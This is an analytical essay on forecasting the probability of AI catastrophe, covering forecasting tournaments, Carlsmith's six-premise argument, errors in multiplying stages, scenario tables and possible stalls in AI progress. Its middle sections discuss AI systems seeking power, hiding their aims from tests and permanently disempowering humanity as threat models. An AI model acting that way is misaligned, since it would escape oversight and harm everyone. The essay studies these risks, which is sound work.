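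Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

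### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months, neither side had moved the other much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They suspect that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, especially on long-range questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were about the long-range risk.

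The first of these findings can be explained more charitably, because someone who expects the danger to start when powerful AI arrives would also give ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain charitably, though people who mostly talk to like-minded colleagues could make that mistake without reasoning badly about AI.

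The debate was also weaker than its design suggests. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One participant recalled that by the time the two sides met, people had been taking part for months and nobody had to post in the forum. Another thought that written comments were the wrong format for such complicated disagreements. These are a few people's recollections, but they are a reason not to conclude that argument can't change anyone's mind. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, split into a concerned group that put the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. It asked them to look for the questions that divided them.

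Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, seemed to favour the sceptics. Among the top-scoring fifth of experts, the median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. But that fifth contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may be weak evidence that they can forecast events as far off as 2100.

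### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
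|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but this assumes the results are independent. The unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models probably explains most of them, so the appropriate ratio may be closer to that of a single question.

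The same tendency made the experts less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts' better results on AI need not reflect any special insight into the subject, because a general habit of expecting fast technological progress would explain both those results and their worse ones here.

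Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend algorithm.

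The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about any of the long-run risks. For now, neither the sceptics nor the concerned can claim to be the better forecasters. A correlation would have been hard to detect, however, because only some of the 38 questions concerned AI.

The AI results weaken low estimates that depended on slow progress. But the median superforecaster's estimate rose only about fourfold on the assumption of AGI by 2070, and it remained far below the experts'. The remaining difference comes from beliefs about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a mathematics competition doesn't test those beliefs. So an expert's correct forecast of the Olympiad gold shows some understanding of AI capabilities, but it doesn't establish that AI will escape human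 control.

### How far ahead forecasting skill extends

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the much nearer future. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions in the American intelligence community's 2011–2015 tournament looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A forecast of 0.38% for 2100 is outside both ranges. Checking whether someone's 0.38% forecasts come true 0.38% of the time would take many hundreds of comparable questions, since only about one in 263 of the events would happen even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

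Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from. Most lacked probabilities, and many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues provided better evidence in 2023 with *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. In both years, specialists and well-informed generalists estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1997 they also estimated which borders would change. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measures how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an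 event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 years, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no consistent advantage.

Long-range forecasting skill therefore exists, at least for slow-moving matters with well-understood causes. Tetlock and colleagues list several limits to this evidence, including small samples and forecasters who had little time to think. Some of the questions were also easy. The score measures only ranking, which is a more serious problem when applying this evidence to AI. Dividing every forecast probability by ten would leave the scores unchanged. Ranking Pakistan above Norway is useful, but an AI catastrophe is a single event, and the dispute is about whether its probability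 is 0.4% or 40%.

Tetlock and colleagues also point to a well-documented tendency to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. This tendency could make some people's forecasts for 2100 too low relative to their own forecasts for 2030.

Statistical models can forecast reasonably well over long periods if they have enough historical data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* found that simple models using long annual records from many countries gave fairly well-calibrated ranges for several economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. No such record exists for powerful AI. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but they call extending this method to distant questions an open problem. The tournament's next batch of answers is due in 2030. One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom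 will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

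## How an estimate is put together from steps and scenarios

Many forecasters build their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from smaller judgements that other people can examine, because neither base rates nor forecasting records settle the question. One method is to list the steps that lead to catastrophe, estimate how likely each is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Another is to divide the future into scenarios and average the risk across them. Both methods are mathematically sound, but it is easy to choose the steps or scenarios badly.

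### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of steps comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

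His argument has six premises, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
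5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%.

The third premise is narrower than "alignment is hard". Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need systems that behave well in the situations they meet, and he was much less sure how hard that is. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look good enough to use. He expected ordinary tests to expose many problems unless a system hid its aims, and he wasn't sure how common such deception would be. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times that of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

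Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress alone would hardly explain that increase, because the product would rise only to 7.9% if the first premise were certain, and to 9.9% if the second were certain too. He had probably also become more pessimistic about some of the later steps.

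### The same premises with other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own estimates, most of them premise by premise. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares), with the middle of the group around 3%. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, who first answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the results. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with the figures from Carlsmith and two reviewers, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

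| Premise | Garfinkel | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 30% | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 15% | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 25% | 65% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 30% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 75% | 40% | 95% | 98% |
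| Product of the six | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 65% |

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but multiplying their six probabilities gives 0.4% for one and 44% for the other. The gap is more than a hundredfold because all six moderate disagreements run in the same direction. Two people can therefore find each other fairly reasonable on any one premise and still reach very different estimates.

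The superforecasters put the first three premises together at 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they put the last three at 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They mostly accept that such systems will come and that safe ones will be harder to build, but they expect people to contain the failures. In the 2022 tournament, too, part of the disagreement seemed to be about how fragile civilisation is. Arguments about when powerful AI will arrive, or even about how hard alignment is, would therefore probably leave most of the gap between them and Carlsmith in place.

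Their 40% for the last premise may be an ethical judgment rather than a forecast. Carlsmith gives it less weight because he thinks whether permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. If his 95% replaced their 40%, the product of their probabilities would be 0.5%.

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This can happen even if each forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two steps at 90% and 30%, 30% and 90%, and 30% and 30%. The median for each step is 30%, so the product of the medians is 9%, but two of the three people have a product of 27%, which makes the median product 27%. The superforecasters may also have given higher answers when they estimated the whole event directly. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control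 AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those answers imply at least 2.4%, for a later deadline and a somewhat different event. Oddly, they thought AGI half as likely by 2070 as APS systems. The definitions differ enough to allow this, but Carlsmith doubts they justify so large a gap.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments hadn't changed his view much, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than he did. But he accepted that their low numbers should make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

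### Too many steps, or the wrong probabilities for them

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him roughly an even chance at each, for about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump passed the first four. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *The multiple stage fallacy* that Silver's logic then gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Passing four stages was evidence that Trump was stronger than he had looked. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver's low forecast may have been reasonable in August, and the more likely mistake was to keep using 50% for the later stages.

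In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, a forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a small number for almost anything. Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, and people find it hard to imagine a world where they have.

A hidden common cause can make the error very large. Suppose that governments and companies will turn out to be either competent or incompetent at handling AI, with even odds. If they are competent, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and if they are incompetent, each has a 90% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

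0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

If the first step happens, that is evidence of incompetence, so the second step then has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. A forecaster who assigns 50% to each of the three steps has left out this evidence.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares suspected that the number of steps had produced much of Carlsmith's 5%. He argued that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%, so the result for n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's result lies between them. Soares's own estimate was also lower with more steps, at 69% for six and 77% for three.

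Carlsmith anticipated the problem and included a three-step version in his report. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. That also comes to about 5%, so his answer didn't move towards 12.5%. But this is a weak test, because he tried to keep the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six premises. Randomly assigning different people to the short and long versions would be a better test.

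A shorter chain isn't necessarily better, because each step can hide several others. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc discusses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who gives each a 50% chance gets 25%. The second premise covers everything in Carlsmith's second to sixth, but a reader can accept or reject it without thinking about any of them. The argument also covers the next few thousand years, so its result isn't comparable with a forecast for 2070.

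### Other routes, and Soares's case that survival is the long chain

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives a minimum, because catastrophe could still happen if one of them is false. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity rather than for profit, or release a dangerous one by accident. Carlsmith added one or two percentage points for such cases. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things. One reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, put the probability of the six-step route at 30% and of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%.

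Soares thinks this framing is backwards, because he sees catastrophe as the default and survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. His review illustrates this with invented probabilities for three things humanity needs: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that approaches alignment seriously and competently (60%). Each probability looks moderate, but multiplied together they give only a 22.5% chance of survival.

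Soares's 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* gives a longer list of conditions for avoiding ruin. A leading developer needs enough time to make its system safe before a rival releases an unsafe one. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under pressure to launch, and the developer must not leak its methods. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

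Soares's list is open to the objection he had made to Carlsmith, and he conceded much of it. The conditions are correlated, because a world that meets one is more likely to meet the others. He accepted that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. In the example of competent and incompetent institutions, three requirements for survival would all hold with a probability of 36.5%, compared with 12.5% if they were independent. Correlation of this kind raises the probability of whichever outcome a forecaster has written as a chain of requirements, whether that is survival or catastrophe. Soares still expects ruin because he thinks humanity is unlikely to become competent enough, and he said his whole argument could fail if he is wrong about this.

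His conditions also don't form a true chain, in which failing any one would be fatal. He allowed that an excellent technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are closer to being strictly necessary, because it is hard to imagine AI systems disempowering humanity without doing a trillion dollars of damage along the way. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that it also assumes an early misaligned system would succeed in defeating humanity, the step the superforecasters doubted most.

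In reply to the general criticism, Carlsmith said that some events really do need many things to happen. Nobody should expect to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack, and breaking that prediction into parts is the right way to see why. He thought a good chain should have as many steps as the event requires and should treat any common cause as a step of its own. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't determine how many steps an AI catastrophe requires.

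*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that listing routes to an outcome has its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give a total of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten depend on the same unlikely event, the total could be as low as 5%. Someone who slightly overestimates the probability of every route can also make almost any outcome look probable by adding more routes.

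### A chain that ends at 2.76%

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025 has several of these problems. The author took eleven reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone from a list by the debate host Liron Shapira, and gave most of them a probability. These included 15% that AGI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness with it, and 50% that the most powerful AI won't try to take over. The author then used a flowchart to combine these judgements into a 30.63% probability of doom.

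The author then adjusted this figure for outside evidence. Earlier prophecies of doom had failed (a factor of 0.75), superforecasters saw little risk (0.2), and developers and governments were carrying on as though the risk were manageable (0.6). The result was

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%.

This last calculation is wrong because it multiplies the probability by the three factors. They are likelihood ratios, so they should multiply the odds instead. A probability of 30.63% is odds of 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.040 to 1, or 3.8%. The difference is small here, but someone who started at 90% would get 8% by the essay's method and 45% by the correct one.

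The author's choice of factors matters more. Without the factor for superforecasters, the corrected estimate would be about 17%. The essay supports that factor with an estimate of 0.12%, which it attributes to superforecasters in general. But the figure came from the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, and a commenter pointed out that the organisers had looked for sceptics. The superforecasters also presumably knew that earlier prophecies had failed, so the first two factors partly count the same evidence twice. The factor for developers is harder to justify now that Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers have warned in public that AI could kill everyone.

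The first stage may contain another overlap. If intelligence brought moral goodness, powerful AI would be aligned by default. Alignment by default makes up 40 of the 50 percentage points for "won't try to take over". The essay therefore lowers the risk twice for the same reason, unless that 40% already assumes that intelligence doesn't bring goodness.

Before writing, the author already believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and acknowledged that readers should be suspicious when a long calculation confirms its author's prior view. Still, nobody could have found these problems if the author had only stated "about 3%".

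### Dividing the future into scenarios

The scenario method rests on the law of total probability. If the scenarios S₁, S₂ and so on don't overlap and together cover every possible future, then

P(catastrophe) = P(S₁) × P(catastrophe | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(catastrophe | S₂) + …

where the vertical bar means "given". A chain is the special case in which a forecaster counts only the scenario where every step happens and treats the risk in all the others as zero. This is why Carlsmith's product is a minimum. A scenario table has room for the other routes, but its author has to find scenarios that don't overlap.

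Some writers work backwards from the outcome. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) starts from a future in which the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and considers what could have led there. This is a good way to find routes to catastrophe that a chain of steps has missed. But it produces the probability of each scenario assuming a catastrophe occurs, which doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

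Yudkowsky asked the opposite question in a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. Traders in Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* bet on what the reason will be. For Yudkowsky, an outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the value that the best possible one would have, and if people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. In a snapshot from after July 2025, these were the leading answers:

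| Reason for an okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Something simple works, such as training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for being kind | 19% |
| Progress is slow and gradual enough for people to experiment safely | 18% |
| Something wonderful that no option describes | 16% |
| Alignment with roughly current methods is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 9% |
| AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 9% |
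| Humanity delays AI and solves alignment with a tremendous effort | 6% |
| A new and much more alignable kind of AI overtakes deep learning | 6% |

If AI goes well, these traders mostly expect it to be because the problem was easier than feared. The four options in which the problem is manageable without a tremendous effort (simple training, slow progress, current methods and AI doing the research) add up to 55%. Success through a tremendous effort has 6%, and a worldwide agreement to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to enhance humans or find another way out has 3%.

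An optimist and a pessimist could both accept these prices. Someone who gives an okay outcome a 90% chance would put "something simple works, and things go well" at 17%, while someone who gives it 30% would put it at about 6%. The options also overlap. Slow progress could be the reason current methods are enough, in which case it is unclear which option would win. The price of a single option is therefore less informative than the combined price of a group of similar ones.

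In a warning attached to the market, Yudkowsky said that people tend to give an outcome more probability when somebody splits it into many parts and leaves the alternative whole. He had written fifteen stories about how things might go well, and each gave readers another chance to overestimate something. The probabilities of the parts should add up to that of the original outcome, but people are reluctant to give any item on a list a probability close to zero. The same tendency may have affected the AI researchers' answers to the five-outcome question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

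The forum post *60+ Possible Futures* makes the effect easy to calculate. It lists 51 futures with AGI, and humanity dies out in eight of them. A reader who gave every future the same weight would put extinction at 16%. But two of the eight differ only in whether the AI that kills everyone is conscious. Splitting all eight in a similar way would produce 16 extinction futures out of 59, raising the reader's estimate to 27% without any new information about AI. Few people would weight the list so crudely, but even a slight tendency to weight futures equally biases the result. Forecasters can guard against this by estimating the broad outcomes first and only then dividing them.

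### A table with five scenarios

The following figures are invented to show how the method works. "Disorderly" means that powerful AI arrives amid accidents, conflict or improvised emergency measures.

| Scenario | Share of futures | Risk of catastrophe within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 15% | 1% | 0.15 points |
| Humans are enhanced first | 2% | 5% | 0.10 points |
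| Alignment is easy | 40% | 5% | 2.00 points |
| Alignment is hard, but order holds | 28% | 15% | 4.20 points |
| Alignment is hard and the arrival is disorderly | 15% | 60% | 9.00 points |
| Total | 100% | | 15.5% |

The last scenario covers less than a sixth of the futures but contributes 58% of the risk. Doubling the share for a stall to 30%, and scaling the other scenarios down in proportion, lowers the total risk from 15.5% to 12.9%. Doubling the share for enhancement instead lowers the total only to 15.2%. Moving ten percentage points from the last scenario to "alignment is easy" lowers it from 15.5% to 10.0%.

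Moving a share of the futures from one row to another changes the total by that share times the difference between the two rows' risks. Moving ten points from the last row to "alignment is easy" lowers the total by 5.5 points, because the two rows' risks differ by 55 percentage points. Moving the same ten points from "alignment is easy" to a stall would lower it by only 0.4 points. If two people agree on the last two rows, then disagreeing about whether AI will stall or turn out easy to align would hardly affect their estimates.

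With these numbers, the disputes that matter most are whether alignment is hard and, if it is, whether powerful AI would arrive in disorder. The risk within the last row matters about as much as the row's share, since halving that risk from 60% to 30% would bring the total down to 11%. Enhancement hardly matters unless a forecaster has reason to give it a share far above 2%, and even at 20% the total would be 13.5%. Ruling out a stall would raise the total only to 18%, but becoming sure of one would lower it to 1%. The share for a stall would have to reach about 60% to halve the original estimate.

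These comparisons depend as much on the invented risks as on the shares. For someone who thinks a disorderly arrival is only a little more dangerous than an orderly one, disorder would matter much less.

They also change one thing at a time, whereas real evidence usually changes several. Suppose researchers discover that alignment is harder than they thought, and a forecaster moves ten percentage points from "easy" to the two "hard" rows. If the share of hard cases that are disorderly stays at about 35%, the total rises to 18%. If the difficulty causes accidents and panic, so that half of the hard cases are disorderly, the total rises to 21.6%. But the discovery might frighten governments and companies into being careful. If only a fifth of the hard cases were then disorderly, the total would fall to 14.5%, lower than before the discovery, even though alignment had turned out to be harder.

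The result for a stall is just as sensitive, because it depends on which futures the stall replaces. Scaling the other rows down in proportion assumes that a stall is equally likely to replace any of them. The total would fall only to 14.9% if the extra 15 points came entirely from futures in which alignment is easy, but to 6.6% if they came entirely from the disorderly ones. So a forecaster who hears that AI progress may soon slow has to ask what would have happened without the slowdown.

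## If AI progress stalls: AI winters and hardware plateaus

The cause of a stall largely determines how long it lasts and what happens afterwards, and therefore how much it would lower an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In an AI winter, funding and interest collapse for years. In a hardware plateau, people still want to build larger systems, but physical, energy or financial limits slow the growth of available computing power. Current methods could also reach a limit, so that using ten times as many chips would produce a model that is barely more useful.

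One kind of stall can lead to another. If models stopped improving, disappointed investors might bring on an AI winter, and chip makers would then cancel new factories. But a chip shortage would still leave researchers free to look for better algorithms, while a winter would put many of them out of work.

### The two historical winters

AI has had two winters of roughly six years each, the first beginning around 1974. Researchers had promised machines that would translate languages and understand speech, but their programs worked only on small, artificial problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had delivered little of what it had promised, and the government withdrew most of its support. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time.

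The second winter began around 1987, after a commercial boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply thousands of hand-written rules. These systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their authors hadn't foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed once ordinary machines could do the same work, and DARPA cut its spending again.

Two AI winters in about seventy years would suggest a roughly one in four chance that another begins within ten years. This base rate rests on two cases, and a lot has changed since. In both winters, a small number of funders withdrew support from a technology that few people used. Today AI companies have paying customers. Scott Alexander points out in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that their revenue has grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage, and that AI has so far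 spread faster than the PC in nearly every way.

Investment is also much larger, so a crash would do more damage. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the value of leading AI companies, which then stood at $14.2 million per employee. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, but also gave a 25% chance that the figure would fall to $13 million or less in 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panelists saw a bubble in the high valuations and the rapid construction of data centres.

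An AI investment bubble could burst without causing an AI winter. After the dot-com crash of 2000, many internet companies went bankrupt, but the number of people online kept growing, and later companies used the cables that the bankrupt ones had laid. An AI crash would leave behind trained models and data centres that people could keep using. It would mostly delay the training of larger models, so its effect might resemble a hardware plateau more than the AI winter of the 1970s.

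### Which limits could bind, and when

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, using data from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated total, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Four more years of growth at the same rate would bring the largest training run to about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 300 times as many, but several things could prevent that.

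Forecasters mention chips more than any other limit. AI companies have grown faster than the chip industry by spending more and taking a larger share of the most advanced chips. Once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip makers build factories, which takes years. Alexander expects a "world compute bottleneck" in about 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expected growth in training compute to slow, although they are known for forecasting very fast progress.

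Memory may already be a limit. AI processors need very fast memory beside them, and nearly all of it comes from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. New memory factories take years to build, so the shortage could last until about the time of Alexander's bottleneck. Such a shortage raises prices and delays orders, but manufacturers respond by expanding.

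For electricity, the best guide is the forecast for hyperscale data centres, those that draw at least 100 megawatts. Their capacity was 36 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, and LEAP's median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which means growth of about 17% a year. The International Energy Agency's projections run from 62 to 108 gigawatts. If the LEAP forecast is right and chips also do 40% more calculations per unit of electricity each year, the total computing power of these data centres would grow by about 64% a year, far below the 4.3-fold growth in training runs. Companies can make up the difference by moving capacity from other uses to training, but not for long, so if these forecasts are about right, the growth of training runs has to slow by around 2030.

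It is harder to predict when a shortage of data would slow progress. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. But developers can also choose and clean their text better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. So developers could keep improving their data after running out of new text, but if those improvements also stopped, progress would lose the larger of these two sources. The study's training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-millionth of GPT-6 Astra's total, and the proportions may be different at full scale.

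Capital would eventually run short even if nothing else did. Suppose that the largest training run of 2026 cost $1 billion and that a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. Sustaining 4.3-fold annual growth in computation would then mean roughly tripling the cost every year, to about $80 billion in 2030 and more than $6 trillion in 2034, which no company could pay. If the starting cost is wrong by a factor of ten, the date when the money runs out moves by only about two years. Investors might lose patience much earlier.

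Training compute is therefore unlikely to keep growing at its past rate beyond about 2030. But if growth slowed to 64% a year, computing power would still increase sevenfold in four years.

### Why progress could continue with little more hardware

Companies can also get more out of the chips they have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also presents internal data on the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They include models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

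backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure covers later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that a company can advance with modest training runs, but weaker evidence that its very best models needed no more than that.

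Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan compared three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The companies measure text prediction on different data, so comparisons are safest within one company. These results mean that a limit on the first stage would not by itself stop progress, although reinforcement learning also takes computing power.

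Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company may need few chips to train the model it releases but needs many more for the experiments used to work out how to train it. A hardware plateau would limit these experiments too.

How much that matters depends on whether more research labour can make up for a lack of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

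L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If AI systems multiplied the labour by ten while computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If both grew tenfold, it would be ten times as fast. In this model a plateau slows an AI-driven acceleration without ending it. But the formula assumes that labour can always substitute for chips to some extent. Tadepalli also observes that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. If that were strictly true, ten times as many researchers would mostly produce a longer queue of untested ideas.

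Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, such gains would run out. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the measurement much. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

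### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI systems are doing enough research to speed up progress, it might continue through a hardware plateau. In an October 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more computing power to supply its faster researchers, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half.

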